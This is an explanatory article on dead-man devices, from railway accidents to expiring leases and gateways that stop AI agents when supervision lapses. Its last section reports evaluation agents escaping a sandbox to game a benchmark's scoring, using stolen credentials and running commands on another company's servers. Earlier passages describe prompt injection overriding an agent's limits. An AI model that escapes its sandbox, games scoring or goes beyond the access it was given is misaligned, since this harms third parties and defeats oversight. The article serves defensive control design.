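The objection is still a good reason to keep the fallback as simple as the surroundings allow. European class C4 drones, which are mostly model aircraft, may have hardly any automatic control, so their lost-link assistance can merely move the flight controls to a preset position. This crude response may be enough over an empty field. A delivery vehicle on a quiet street with a limit of 30 kilometres per hour may be safer braking gently in its lane than trying to change lanes. If braking in its lane is all a vehicle can do when the link fails, its operator should keep it off motorways.

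## What does a dead-man device prove about the person holding it?

A dead-man device, such as a pedal that a train driver must hold down, is meant to detect an absent or inattentive supervisor, which a radio heartbeat does not do. But the machine keeps running as long as the required action continues, even if the person has fallen asleep or died with a foot on the pedal.

Much of the evidence on how well dead-man devices work comes from railways, where designers found that drivers could perform the required action without paying attention.

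### From holding a handle to answering a prompt

An ordinary throttle stays where the driver leaves it, so a train whose driver collapses keeps going. A spring-loaded handle or pedal returns to its off position when the driver lets go, which applies the brakes. It fails if the driver's hand clenches around the handle or their body slumps onto the pedal.

A three-position enabling switch stops the machine if the person holding it clenches their hand. Technicians hold one when they work beside a robot arm, for instance to program it. The arm can move only while the technician holds the switch in its middle position. It stops if the technician lets go, and also if they squeeze harder, as people may do when startled. After squeezing, the technician has to release the switch completely before the arm can move again.

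A strap or wedge can still defeat a three-position switch by applying a steady, moderate force. The vigilance device, which American railways call an alerter, therefore requires the driver to take a new action at intervals. The NSW Ministry of Transport's official accident investigation, *Waterfall*, describes the usual cycle as a wait, a warning light, a warning sound and then the brakes. On traditional Chinese equipment, according to *Design of a Fatigue Detection System for High-Speed Trains*, the driver must press a pedal at least once every 30 seconds. Otherwise an alarm sounds, and the train brakes if the driver still hasn't pressed the pedal after 7 seconds.

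| Device | What the person must do | Earlier failure it addresses | What can still defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring-loaded handle or pedal | Keep holding it | The throttle stays open after the driver collapses | A clenched hand, a slumped body or a weight |
| Three-position switch | Hold it with moderate force | A clenched hand keeps the machine running | A steady force in the right range |
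| Vigilance device | Respond again at intervals | A wedge or a resting leg holds the control in position | A reflex, or another machine that resets the timer |

### The Waterfall accident

On 31 January 2003, a four-car passenger train carrying 47 passengers and two crew left Waterfall station, south of Sydney. Shortly afterwards, the power went to full and stayed there. About 70 seconds later, the train overturned on a left-hand curve at roughly 117 kilometres per hour. The crash killed the driver and six passengers.

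The NSW Ministry of Transport's investigators found it highly probable that the driver had become incapacitated, possibly because of a heart problem. Nobody had switched on the train's data loggers, so the investigators had to reconstruct the journey from tests and simulations. They also found signs of fatigue. The driver had just returned from a five-week holiday to early morning shifts, and may have fallen asleep for moments at a time. The pedal should have stopped the train whether he was incapacitated or asleep.

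The train, a Tangara, had a pedal that already used the three-position principle. The driver had to hold it in a central position, and too much or too little pressure cut the power and applied the emergency brakes. However, the pedal took much more force to set than to keep set. On the trains investigators measured, setting it took 84 to 96 newtons, roughly the weight of 8.5 to 10 kilograms. It then stayed set until the force fell to between 39 and 54 newtons, or about 4 to 5.5 kilograms. The driver weighed about 118 kilograms, and the NSW Ministry of Transport concludes that the weight of his legs probably kept the pedal set after he collapsed.

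He could have used a twist handle instead of the pedal. Either control alone was enough to keep the train running, so the handle did not add a second safeguard. If a limp leg held the pedal down, the train would continue even if nobody was touching the handle.

Investigators tested this explanation in a simulator with three police volunteers of the driver's height and weight, who pretended to be incapacitated. The weight of their legs held the pedal when they had both feet forward on it or crossed their legs with one foot on it. Knees wedged under the desk or feet wedged under a heater also held it. A limp hand sometimes held the twist handle, but the testers could not reliably repeat this. The tests show that a collapse could leave the pedal down without any effort by the driver, but three volunteers of similar build are too few to show how often this would happen.

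The operator, the State Rail Authority, had known about the problem for more than 14 years. In November 1988, one of its instructors wrote that "the weight of my legs will hold the deadman during motoring". The manufacturer first reported that it could not reproduce this, then calculated in 1991 that the driver would have to weigh more than 115 kilograms for this to happen. Three successive safety reports confirmed that a driver could wedge the pedal down with his foot, according to Railway Gazette, but the authority filed and forgot them. Its routine tests checked that the pedal worked under a foot but not that it released under a limp leg, so they could not reveal the weakness.

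Some drivers also defeated the pedal by wedging a flag handle between it and the desk. Investigators examined a random sample of 29 cars and found wear marks consistent with this in every one. In eight, somebody had added a gum-like substance that would help hold a stick in place. Maintenance staff may have made some of the marks, but the investigators thought it more likely that drivers had made them while deliberately circumventing the pedal. The marks do not show how many drivers did this or how often, and nothing suggested that the driver who died had ever done it. Drivers had complained of injuries similar to repetitive strain from using the dead-man system, so some may have wedged the pedal just to rest.

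### What the inquiries recommended

The investigators told the State Rail Authority to correct the pedal urgently, particularly for drivers over 110 kilograms. They wanted all operators to make sure that nobody could use cab equipment to defeat a safety device, even by accident. They also recommended stricter medical standards and research into tamper-proof systems that combine dead-man, vigilance and speed controls.

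In its final report, published in January 2005, a separate Special Commission of Inquiry recommended that every train have at least two independent engineering defences against an incapacitated driver (Office of the National Rail Safety Regulator, *Status of Waterfall rail accident recommendations*, 2018). The state government supported this in principle and replied that nearly all of its passenger trains already complied. By March 2020, the regulator had verified action on 163 of the commission's 177 recommendations (Office of the National Rail Safety Regulator, *Implementation of the NSW Government's response to the Final Report*, 2020).

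A study for the Special Commission concluded that a vigilance device of the kind already fitted to some intercity trains would have prevented the accident by braking the train to below the speed at which it overturned. But the investigators warned against relying on vigilance devices alone, because on another stretch of track a train could reach a dangerous speed before the shortest warning cycle ended. A pedal acts as soon as the driver's foot comes off it. A vigilance device takes longer, but it can also detect an unresponsive driver whose foot stays on the pedal. A train is therefore safer with both, as long as each can apply the brakes by itself.

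### Alerters on American freight locomotives

In the United States, 49 CFR 229.140 requires an alerter on any freight locomotive that leads a train at more than 25 miles per hour (40 kilometres per hour). The text in FindLaw, current as of January 2025, sets the time before the alarm with a formula:

**seconds before the alarm = 2400 ÷ speed in miles per hour**

The actual interval must be within 10 seconds of the result. At 60 miles per hour, the alarm sounds after 40 seconds without a response, and at 30 miles per hour after 80 seconds. In both cases the train travels two-thirds of a mile (just over a kilometre). Below 20 miles per hour, the interval is between 110 and 130 seconds. If the driver does not respond to the alarm, the alerter applies the brakes. The rule does not set a time limit for the response.

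The driver can reset the alerter's timer with a button, but operating the throttle, brakes, horn or bell can also reset it. At least three of the six control movements listed in the rule must do so at any time. A driver who is busy with the controls may therefore never hear the alarm. This makes the alerter less annoying, but it also means that actions a driver may perform out of habit can reset the timer.

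### Locomotives controlled from the ground

In rail yards, an operator may walk beside the track and control a locomotive by radio with a unit worn on a harness. The rule for these locomotives, 49 CFR 229.15, requires them to stop when the radio link is lost and also requires two checks on the operator.

| Event | Time limit | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The radio signal stops | No more than 5 seconds | Full service braking and no traction power |
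| The operator does not reset the alertness device | No more than 60 seconds | Service braking and no traction power |
| The unit tilts past a set angle | None stated | Emergency braking and no traction power |

The 5-second limit for a lost signal is ten times the half-second that IEC 62745 recommends for industrial machines. Systems built since September 2012 limit the locomotive to 15 miles per hour (24 kilometres per hour). At that speed, it travels about 34 metres in 5 seconds and about 400 metres in 60 seconds before the brakes begin to act.

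The tilt sensor detects when the operator falls and can stop the locomotive much sooner than the alertness device, whose timer may have almost a minute left. But an operator who loses consciousness while leaning against a wagon may stay upright, and then only the alertness device will detect the collapse.

Stopping the locomotive does not bring help to the operator, so many units also send an emergency radio alert when the operator falls, according to the Association of American Railroads' *Remote-Control Locomotive Key Facts*. Under the rule published on FindLaw, systems built after 6 September 2012 must notify the railway automatically, and a person working alone may not use an older system without this feature.

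Some units let the operator switch off the tilt sensor temporarily, which is useful for work that involves bending down. The sensor must come back on within 60 seconds unless the operator renews the bypass, so an operator who forgets to restore it is without that protection for a minute at most. The railway must also test the tilt sensor and the alertness device at the start of every shift and whenever somebody links a unit to a locomotive.

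### Answering without waking up

Early on 9 August 1990, a freight train passed a stop signal near Sugar Valley, Georgia, and hit another train, killing three crew members. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, concluded that the driver had been asleep, distracted or inattentive. In its *Safety Recommendation* (1991), the board also considered why the alerter had not stopped the train.

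The alerter seemed to be working, because the driver remembered resetting it earlier. According to the event recorder, enough time passed between his last throttle movement and the collision for the alerter to warn him again. The train did not brake by itself, so he had probably reset the timer. The alerter flashed a bright light about 10 seconds before it made a sound, and a sleeping person can perceive a familiar light through closed eyelids and respond by reflex. The National Transportation Safety Board suggests that the driver may have touched a switch without fully waking.

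This explanation is plausible but unproven, since nobody saw him do it and the timing depends partly on an estimated distance. Earlier alerters interfered so much with drivers' work that drivers often tampered with them, but a driver could reset the improved model without conscious thought.

The National Transportation Safety Board recommended research into an alerter that requires thought to reset. By 1997, American regulators had begun work on a modification to stop dozing drivers from resetting existing alerters, according to a later letter from the board.

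### When a machine answers for the driver

Two freight trains collided head-on at Hoxie, Arkansas, on 17 August 2014, killing two crew members. The southbound driver had passed a stop signal. Before the collision, he had switched on a horn sequencer, a device that repeats the horn pattern required at level crossings. It ran for just over four minutes.

On locomotives of this series, every blast of the horn reset the alerter. The driver started the first blast, but the sequencer produced all the others. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Locomotive Alerters Resetting Without Direct Engineer Action* (2015; "engineer" is the American term for a train driver) identifies two periods during those four minutes when the alerter could have sounded if the sequencer had not kept resetting it. The driver switched the sequencer off 44 seconds before the impact, but at the train's speed the alarm needed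 53 seconds to sound.

The Federal Railroad Administration could not determine whether an alarm would have prevented the collision. The crash had destroyed the leading locomotive's recorder, and investigators relied on data from a trailing locomotive that was probably wired the same way. The driver may also have been resetting the alerter by hand.

The design fault is much clearer than its part in the accident. Tests on another locomotive confirmed that automatic horn blasts reset the timer, and the railway modified all 40 locomotives in the series. The current rule allows the alerter to reset when the driver moves the horn control, but not when a sequencer sounds the horn. After the accident, American investigators issued urgent recommendations about inputs that reset the timer without showing that a crew member is engaged (*NTSB Issues Urgent Safety Recommendations to Ensure Alertness Devices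 Work as Intended*, Occupational Health & Safety, 2015).

### Watching the eyes, or watching the train

An alerter can also look for sleepiness directly, for example by monitoring the driver's eyelids, though even a perfect eyelid monitor would show only whether the driver's eyes were open. *Systems Approach to the Design of Locomotive Fatigue Management Technologies* (Aboukhalil, 2006) simulated a system that combined an activity monitor with an infrared camera that measured eyelid closure. When the alarm sounded only if both detected drowsiness, false alarms fell by about a factor of ten, and the probability of missing a drowsy driver rose by only a few percentage points. Results could differ in a real cab.

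Asking the driver a question would be a stricter test. A driver who correctly adds two numbers on a screen is almost certainly awake, but doing the sum takes his attention off the track and doesn't show that he has understood the last signal.

The alternative is to check what the train is doing. The National Transportation Safety Board's letter on Sugar Valley also called for a control system that monitors each train's position and speed. Such a system could have detected that the train was not going to stop at the signal and braked it. It would work equally well whether the driver was asleep or had misread the signal.

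### How much does a response prove?

A simple calculation shows why an unanswered prompt is much more informative than an answered one. Suppose that an alert driver answers 99% of prompts, a dozing driver answers 30% by reflex, and drivers are dozing at 1 prompt in 100. These figures are invented, but they give the following results for 10,000 prompts:

| | Driver alert | Driver dozing | Share dozing |
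|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt answered | 9,801 | 30 | 0.3% |
| Prompt not answered | 99 | 70 | 41% |

Before the prompt, the chance that the driver is dozing is 1%. An answer lowers it to 0.3%, and silence raises it to 41%. The device catches 70 of the 100 dozing drivers, but more than half of its stops are nuisance stops. Several answers in a row may add little reassurance, because a driver who has reset the timer by reflex once may well do it again.

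The device works much better when the driver is unconscious. Such a driver answers almost no prompts, so the train will stop unless something else resets the timer. This is the best argument for keeping these devices despite their faults. They also do not depend on a colleague noticing the danger in time. At Waterfall, the guard could have applied the emergency brakes, but he had not been trained to recognise a speeding train and realised too late that the train was out of control.

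A response to a prompt is much weaker evidence that a driver understands what is happening than that he is awake. A driver who has misread a signal is as awake as one who has read it correctly, and will probably answer as many prompts. **The response proves only that a particular action occurred.** An engineer can infer from it with some reliability that a person is present, with less reliability that he is awake, and with very little reliability that he understands what the machine is doing.

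A heartbeat that a computer generates automatically doesn't support even the first of these inferences, because it continues after the supervisor leaves. A click to approve an AI agent's next step is better evidence because a person probably made it, but people can click out of habit, just as drivers can reset an alerter out of habit.

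## How would stop on silence be built for an AI agent?

An operator can make an AI agent stop on silence by giving it a permission that expires after, say, 60 seconds unless the supervisor's signal renews it. Most parts of this design have a counterpart in a radio-controlled machine. The main difference is that an agent can leave work running on other people's computers after it stops.

Suppose a wholesaler's AI agent is moving customer records into a new database and paying suppliers' invoices. It has also started a second agent (a sub-agent) to chase late deliveries. A supervisor is watching from her laptop when the laptop loses its connection.

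### What takes the place of the relays?

An agent acts through tool calls, which are requests to other programs to do things such as send an email or change a database. The AI model writes the request, and ordinary software carries it out. The operator can put a program called a gateway between the two, so that every tool call must pass through it. The gateway then takes the place of the base station and its relays.

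| Radio-controlled machine | AI agent |
|---|---|
| Remote station | The supervisor's console, or a server that acts for her |
| Heartbeat | A signed message that renews the permission |
| Base station with its timer | The gateway in front of the tools |
| Relays open | The gateway refuses calls |
| Motor power | Tool calls, credentials, network access and computing power |
| Safe state | No new actions, and a known state for everything unfinished |
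| Reset button | A person deliberately grants a new permission |

The operator can cut off any of the four things that stand in for motor power, and each leaves something running.

| What the operator withdraws | What stops | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | Every new call through the gateway | Calls by another route, and jobs that a tool has already accepted |
| Credentials (passwords, keys and access tokens) | Requests to services that check whether the credential is still valid | Requests to services that check only its expiry date |
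| Network access | Everything that leaves the agent's computer | Changes to local files, and jobs already running elsewhere |
| Computing power | The agent's own process | Sub-agents on other computers, and jobs already running elsewhere |

Cutting the computing power works like a category 0 stop. It halts the agent mid-task and doesn't reach the sub-agent. A sequence like a category 1 stop is usually better. The gateway refuses new work, a separate recovery program has a minute or two to tidy up, and then the operator's system shuts the agent down.

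The gateway should also hold the credentials and add them to each call. If the agent holds them, it can contact the tools directly. According to *Agent Authenticator* (2026), agents today typically hold broadly scoped secrets that work for anyone who copies them. The paper proposes keeping the keys in hardware and limiting each agent to a mandate signed by a person.

The fallback can still allow some actions. *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents on MPI and Batch-Scheduled HPC* (2026) describes a design for agents on supercomputers that always allows reversible actions but allows irreversible ones only while the permission is live. This would let the wholesaler's agent save its notes after the link fails. The operator has to define "reversible" strictly, though. Reading a customer's file changes nothing, but an agent that can contact an outside service could send it the contents,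 which can't be undone.

### Why the timer must run outside the agent

A faulty agent, like a robot's main computer, may be unable to stop itself. It may also have permission to edit the files that contain its timer.

*Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested the stop controls in six widely used open-source frameworks, the software that runs an agent's steps. These controls let a person approve an action, cancel a run or set a time limit. Operators reasonably expect nothing further to happen once the framework reports a stop. None of the six frameworks fully met that expectation, and in some of them an action took effect after the framework had reported a cancellation or a timeout. The tests used small programs with no AI model, so the failures came from the frameworks themselves.

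Khan's remedy is an external gate that must approve each action before it takes effect. In tests, it blocked every failure found and added about a millisecond to each change. The gate works only if every action goes through it, and the test results come from Khan, who also built it.

Written instructions to the model are a weaker safeguard than controls built into the framework. OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, keeps an agent's limits in a text file that the model reads. *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (2026) notes that prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in material the agent reads) can override such limits. It recommends fixed permission checks where the agent calls its tools.

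Deochake (2026) tested this on a working agent in *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*. After its permission ended, the agent received an injected instruction to ignore authentication errors and carry on. With only written safeguards, it made 20 more successful tool calls. When the tools themselves checked the permission, all 10 of the agent's attempts to continue failed.

The timer has to run in a separate process that the agent has no permission to change. If the gateway holds the agent's credentials, the agent also stops when the gateway crashes, just as a robot stops when its base station loses power.

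### Permissions that expire

The agent's 60-second permission is a lease. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) proposed this method to let workstations keep copies of files without using outdated ones. A workstation with a 10-second lease could read its copy for 10 seconds without contacting the server. Before changing the file, the server requested approval from each leaseholder. If one had crashed and didn't answer, the server waited for its lease to expire and then made the change, so the crash delayed other workstations by at most 10 seconds.

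The wholesaler's agent holds a lease on the right to make tool calls, instead of on a file. The supervisor's console renews the 60-second lease every 20 seconds, so one lost message doesn't end it. If the renewals stop, the lease expires and the gateway refuses further calls.

Shorter leases stop the agent sooner but need more messages. In the file system that Gray and Cheriton studied, the server's load with a 10-second lease was within 5% of what it would have been with a lease that never expired. In Deochake's design, a renewal takes 168 bytes, so renewing the leases of 1,000 sub-agents every 10 seconds uses only about 17 kilobytes a second.

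### Whose clock decides?

A lease can fail if two computers measure time differently. The dangerous case, according to Gray and Cheriton, is a holder that goes on using a lease after the grantor has treated it as expired. This happens if the holder's clock runs slow or the grantor's runs fast. The opposite errors end the lease early, which only causes extra messages. A careful holder therefore stops a little before it has to:

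**usable lease = granted lease − message delay − allowance for clock error**

A 60-second lease is good for 58.5 seconds if the delay is half a second and the allowance is 1 second. The supercomputer design gets the same effect by counting from when a computer sent its request and subtracting a margin.

If the gateway enforces the lease, it can measure the 60 seconds by itself. It should use a monotonic clock, a counter that only moves forward, because the time of day can jump when a computer corrects it. Ordinary quartz clocks drift by about 1.7 seconds a day, according to Deochake, or about a thousandth of a second a minute. Some monotonic clocks pause while the computer sleeps, so a gateway that wakes from sleep should treat every lease as expired.

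The design also has to specify when the 60 seconds begin. If the gateway counts from when a renewal arrives, a renewal delayed by a minute in the network will extend the lease a minute too long. The gateway can instead send a challenge, as Boston Dynamics' robot does, and count from when it sent the challenge, so that a slow reply leaves less time on the lease.

Deochake's protocol has no such gateway. Each tool checks the timestamp on the last heartbeat against its own clock, so the clocks have to agree. When they did, agents lost access at most 40 seconds after the heartbeats stopped. When Deochake set the tool's clock 30 seconds slow, the maximum delay rose to 70 seconds.

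### When an expired agent wakes up

Checking the lease just before each call is not enough if the agent does the checking. *How to do distributed locking* (Kleppmann, 2016) describes a program that checks its lease, finds it valid and then freezes before it writes to a shared file. Programs freeze for many ordinary reasons, sometimes for minutes. When this one resumes, its lease has expired and another program has taken over the file, but it writes anyway. Network delays can do the same damage, and Kleppmann cites an incident at the software company GitHub in which messages arrived about 90 seconds late.

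His solution is a fencing token, a number that goes up each time someone obtains the lease. In his example, a program with token 33 freezes and loses its lease. A second program receives token 34 and writes to the file. When the first program resumes and tries to write with token 33, the storage system refuses because it has already received a write with token 34. Hazelcast, a data platform, has this built in. A program that misses its heartbeats loses its lock, and its old number no longer works. etcd, a database that many cloud systems use for coordination, includes a demonstration of the same problem and solution. In both cases, the storage itself has to check the number.

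Fencing tokens were designed for handing work from one holder to the next, but a stop has no next holder. If the wholesaler's agent loses its lease and no other agent replaces it, the database never receives token 34 and would still accept a delayed write with token 33. Each request therefore also needs an expiry time, which the database compares with its own clock. The token becomes essential when the supervisor starts a new agent while the old one may still resume.

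### Is the agent slow or dead?

If the supervisor's console has heard nothing from the agent for a minute, the agent may have crashed, it may be waiting for a slow reply from the AI model, or the network may have lost its messages. *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* (Chandra and Toueg, 1996) starts from the problem that when messages can take any length of time, no computer can tell for certain whether another has crashed or is only very slow. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson had proved in 1985 that under these conditions no fixed procedure can guarantee that a group of computers reaches a common decision if even one of them may crash, and Chandra and Toueg trace that result to the same uncertainty. A console that treats a timeout as a crash is therefore guessing, and a longer timeout makes the guess more likely to be right but not certain.

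The blog post *more on fischer lynch patterson and the parrot theorem* (2016) objects that engineers often don't need to know whether a process is dead or just slow, because a process that cannot take part is no use either way. A lease works on the same principle, since the gateway refuses calls from an agent whose lease has expired, whether the agent is dead, slow or cut off. Chandra and Toueg mention an older system, Isis, that went further: if it wrongly suspected that a process had crashed, it forced the process to crash.

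Once 60 seconds and a margin for clock error have passed, a lease also lets the supervisor conclude that the gateway is admitting no more calls from the agent, even though she has heard from neither of them. It gives her no information about calls that the gateway admitted earlier.

### Why not send a message that revokes the permission?

A revocation message is the software equivalent of an active stop, and it is faster than waiting for a lease to expire. In one experiment in *Optional Traps* (2026), a gateway offered agents a false credential as bait and revoked the access of any agent that used it. Three agents used it, and the gateway cut each of them off immediately and denied all 58 of their later requests. The other agents kept their access.

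In that case the message did not have to be sent anywhere, because the gateway that made the decision also checked every request. The wholesaler's agent may use a bank, an email service and a database that each check credentials separately, so a revocation has to reach all three. If the bank is unreachable at that moment, or checks only the expiry date, it will keep accepting the old credential. The supervisor also can't send the message, because her laptop is offline.

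If the permission expires by itself, no message has to arrive to revoke it. The bank needs only a clock and a record of the last renewal. Deochake describes this as changing the problem of revocation from delivering messages to proving that the supervisor's side is still active.

The same paper compares the two approaches in a test with five working agents. One group used one-hour access tokens under OAuth 2.0, the usual standard for giving a program access to an account. After Deochake shut down the agent that directed them, the agents made 175 tool calls in the 44.7 seconds before the test ended. At that rate, they would have made about 14,000 before the tokens expired. With heartbeat-bound credentials, the agents made 48 calls in 11.9 seconds and none after that.

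The comparison somewhat overstates the new protocol's advantage, because an hour is a long lifetime for a token. Deochake's headline claim of a 90-fold improvement comes from comparing a 3,600-second token with a 40-second limit. Compared with a 5-minute credential, the improvement would be 7.5-fold. The tests also used a small AI model in a sandbox. But the protocol's main advantage doesn't depend on these details, because the limit stays at about 40 seconds even if the network fails completely.

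Letting access lapse can cause nuisance stops, where an agent is stopped although nothing is wrong. Active revocation can cause them too. In *Optional Traps*, one legitimate agent had the right key but used the bait anyway and lost its access. Like a radio-controlled machine, an agent should have both lapsing access and active revocation.

### How many calls slip through?

The wholesaler's agent makes two tool calls a second, or 7,200 an hour. This rate is realistic, since Goswami (2025) writes in *Agentic JWT* that agents can make thousands of such calls an hour without human oversight. Suppose the wholesaler's agent receives its last renewal at exactly three o'clock.

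If every tool checks the lease, all calls stop by 3:01:

**2 calls per second × 60 seconds = 120 calls**

Now suppose the tools don't check the lease. At the last renewal the agent receives a credential that is valid for 15 minutes, and each tool accepts it until it expires:

**2 calls per second × 900 seconds = 1,800 calls**

The agent has a 60-second lease in both cases, but in the second the lease doesn't limit the number of calls. The number can be slightly higher in a badly designed system that lets the agent exchange its lease for a fresh credential at any time. The agent may do so just before 3:01, which makes 1,920 calls possible. An issuer can prevent this by never letting a credential outlast the lease it was exchanged for.

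Most connections drop between two renewals. If the lease is renewed every 20 seconds, it has 40 to 60 seconds left when the laptop disconnects, so the agent makes another 80 to 120 calls before it expires. Ten sub-agents working at the same rate could make another 1,200 calls in a minute.

The number of calls is only a rough measure of harm, because 119 of the 120 may be database searches and the other a €50,000 payment. A tool that can do serious damage should have a shorter lease or require a person's approval for each call.

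### A half-finished migration, a payment and a sub-agent

When the lease expires at 3:01, the agent has moved 40,000 of 100,000 customer records, has just sent a payment to a supplier, and has a sub-agent negotiating with a haulage firm. The gateway blocks all further calls, but that alone does not put the system in a safe state.

A small database migration can run as a single transaction, which is a group of changes that the database applies together or not at all. If the agent disappears, the database undoes the changes. Moving 100,000 records may take too long for one transaction, so the agent should work in batches, each with its own transaction, and the database should record which batch finished last. The company keeps using the old database until the final batch is in place, so a stop between batches is harmless.

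The interrupted work must still be finished or undone, which the recovery program can do with a credential that covers only this migration. The database must reject late batches from the old agent. *HearthNet* (2026), a research system for smart homes, sorts interrupted tasks into confirmed, in progress and blocked. It hands a task in progress to another agent only if that agent can do the work and receives a new lease. Otherwise the task waits for another attempt or goes to a person.

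Khan defines an action's commit point as the moment after which the tool can no longer revoke the action on its own. Before a payment reaches that point, the gateway can refuse it. Afterwards, a lease cannot recover the money, and a clean stop needs a record of the payment so that a person can decide whether to ask for a refund.

Recovery is difficult when the agent has sent a payment request but received no answer. A new agent that tries again may pay twice, and Khan found frameworks that repeated completed actions when a run resumed. Each payment should therefore carry a unique number so the bank can recognise a repeat. The recovery program should use that number to check the payment's status with the bank before anyone sends more money.

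If the sub-agent has its own 15-minute credential, it can keep negotiating after its parent stops. In Deochake's protocol, a sub-agent's credential works only with a recent heartbeat from its parent. In a test with 49 agents on four levels, shutting down the top agent cut off the other 48 within 16 seconds.

A sub-agent is harder to stop when it works for two principals at once, a case Zhu and Wang (2026) consider in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*. If the wholesaler's sales department also uses the sub-agent, killing it would interrupt legitimate work, but letting it continue unchanged might allow it to finish the stopped agent's tasks under the sales department's authority. The operator has to withdraw only the permission that came from the stopped agent, and the sub-agent may continue only work that someone else has independently authorised.

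Zhu and Wang also explain why stopping a process and revoking a credential don't prove that the work has ended. The sub-agent may have placed an order in a haulage firm's queue at 2:59, and the firm may act on it at 3:10 without checking any credential. In their tests, a late action like this went through when they only cancelled the task, but was rejected when they also added a check at the point where the action takes effect. They ran only a few tests, none with outside providers.

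The protocol reports one of three results: everything under the permission has ended, something is still live, or the evidence is incomplete. If time runs out while the evidence is incomplete, the protocol still reports it as incomplete, never as success. A supervisor's console should likewise display "unknown" for the haulage order until the firm confirms the order's state.

### Renewal by a server or by a person

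The stop can detect only the failure of whatever sends the renewals. If a program on the supervisor's laptop sends them, the agent stops when the laptop loses its connection or she closes the lid. A server in a data centre would keep renewing the lease in both cases, so the agent would continue without her. The agent would still stop if the server or its connection failed, or if an administrator switched off the renewals.

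Automatic renewal doesn't interrupt anyone while it works, so its drawback is nuisance stops. Deochake simulated 100 sub-agents that received a heartbeat every 10 seconds and tolerated three missed ones. When the network lost 10% of the messages, which is a lot within a data centre, tools wrongly refused 0.15% of requests. Tolerating only one missed heartbeat raised this to 1.11%. At the wholesaler's 7,200 calls an hour, these rates would mean about 11 and 80 wrong refusals an hour.

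These figures assume losses are independent. If a server is down for two minutes, every agent that depends on it stops, as Cruise's cars did in San Francisco. An operator with many agents should therefore have a second server that can renew the leases.

Requiring a person to confirm each renewal also detects an absent supervisor, but it takes up her time. The table is based on an eight-hour day and 10 seconds for each confirmation.

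| Length of lease | Confirmations a day | Time spent confirming | Most calls after the last confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 480 | 80 minutes | 120 |
| 15 minutes | 32 | About 5 minutes | 1,800 |
| 1 hour | 8 | About 1 minute | 7,200 |

The one-minute lease would interrupt her all day, and she would soon click without looking, like a train driver who resets an alerter out of habit. The one-hour lease is bearable but allows 7,200 calls after she has gone home. An agent that works overnight would also stop unless someone were on duty to confirm.

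The best arrangement for most agents is probably to combine an automatic lease with human confirmation. The laptop renews a one-minute lease automatically, but only while the supervisor's last hourly confirmation is still valid. The agent then stops within a minute if the connection is lost, and within an hour if the supervisor is absent. For the few actions that could do serious harm in that hour, the gateway can require her approval each time.

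### What is available in 2026

Short-lived credentials are common, but their lifetimes are long for an agent. Deochake gives typical lifetimes of 15 to 60 minutes for OAuth access tokens and about an hour for credentials under SPIFFE, a standard for identifying programs to each other. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, recommends a broker that gives each agent a credential when it starts, limited to one task and the time that task needs. 1Password, which sells tools for managing credentials, also calls for time-limited, revocable access in *how to build secure agent swarms that power autonomous systems*. In these designs the expiry depends on the task, so a credential for a three-hour migration could be valid for three hours even if nobody was supervising.

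Standards for stopping agents are less developed. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which connects them to each other, both let a program request that a task be cancelled, but Zhu and Wang note that neither guarantees the underlying work has stopped. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, has drafts on agent identity and on revoking all of a user's tokens at once. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (2026) lists the revocation draft, dated February 2026, as work in progress. According to Deochake, the task force's proposals for identifying agents depend on reaching an authorisation server over the network.

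Leases appear mainly in research systems. *Nexus* (2026), which directs requests between agents on different devices, gives each registered route a five-second lease. In its test, routes renewed every two seconds were available in all 240 checks, and routes that were not renewed disappeared 5.0 to 5.3 seconds after registration. This shows that short leases can expire on time on real equipment, although the test covered directory entries rather than an agent's permission to act.

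### Heartbeats that don't stop anything

Several agent products and proposals have a "heartbeat" that serves a different purpose from stop on silence. OpenClaw's heartbeat wakes the agent, by default every 30 minutes, so that it can work without being asked. This makes the agent more autonomous, and *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* discusses the heartbeat as something that needs governing.

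In *CORAL* (2026), a research system in which agents search for better solutions to a problem, a heartbeat interrupts an agent and prompts it to reflect on its results. The agents can change how often this happens, which is harmless for a reminder but would make a safety timer useless.

The heartbeat in *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026) is closer to the machine version, but the agent sends it instead of receiving it. A server marks the agent as unreachable and notifies observers after two and a half intervals without a message. This detects a dead agent, whereas a stop on silence has to detect a lost supervisor. The server also clears the mark as soon as the agent sends anything, without requiring a person to reset it. HearthNet is stricter because a returning agent has to update its records and obtain a new lease before it can act.

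A buyer can test what a product's heartbeat does by starting the agent on harmless work, disconnecting the supervisor and counting the tool calls that still succeed. Inspectors test radio-controlled cranes in the same way.

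## Would it stop an agent that misbehaves, spreads or acts to keep running?

A lease stops an AI agent soon after its supervisor's signal disappears, but an agent can do a lot of harm while the signal is still arriving. In July 2026, agents run by OpenAI broke into another company's servers, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that it had lost contact with them. An agent can also leave behind work that keeps running without a lease, or interfere with the stop because stopping would prevent it from finishing its task.

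### An intrusion while the link worked

To measure how well two of its models could exploit software flaws, OpenAI gave agents tasks from a benchmark called ExploitGym and ran them in sandboxes, computing environments closed off from the internet. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and agents that could not solve theirs looked for ways to cheat. According to OpenAI's technical report, they reached the internet by exploiting Artifactory, the program that supplied their software packages. There they found other people's credentials for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July they ran their own commands on 41 of the workers that process Hugging Face's datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories.

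METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, sent investigators to OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged messages on an improvised board inside Artifactory. About 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to find out how the benchmark scored their work.

Neither organisation describes a heartbeat between OpenAI's staff and the agents. The right-hand column of the table is therefore inference.

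| Date in 2026 | What the two reports state | What a heartbeat would probably have done |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert about agents scanning the internal network. On-call staff advise that stopping the run is not required. | Continued. A person asked to confirm the lease would probably have confirmed it. |
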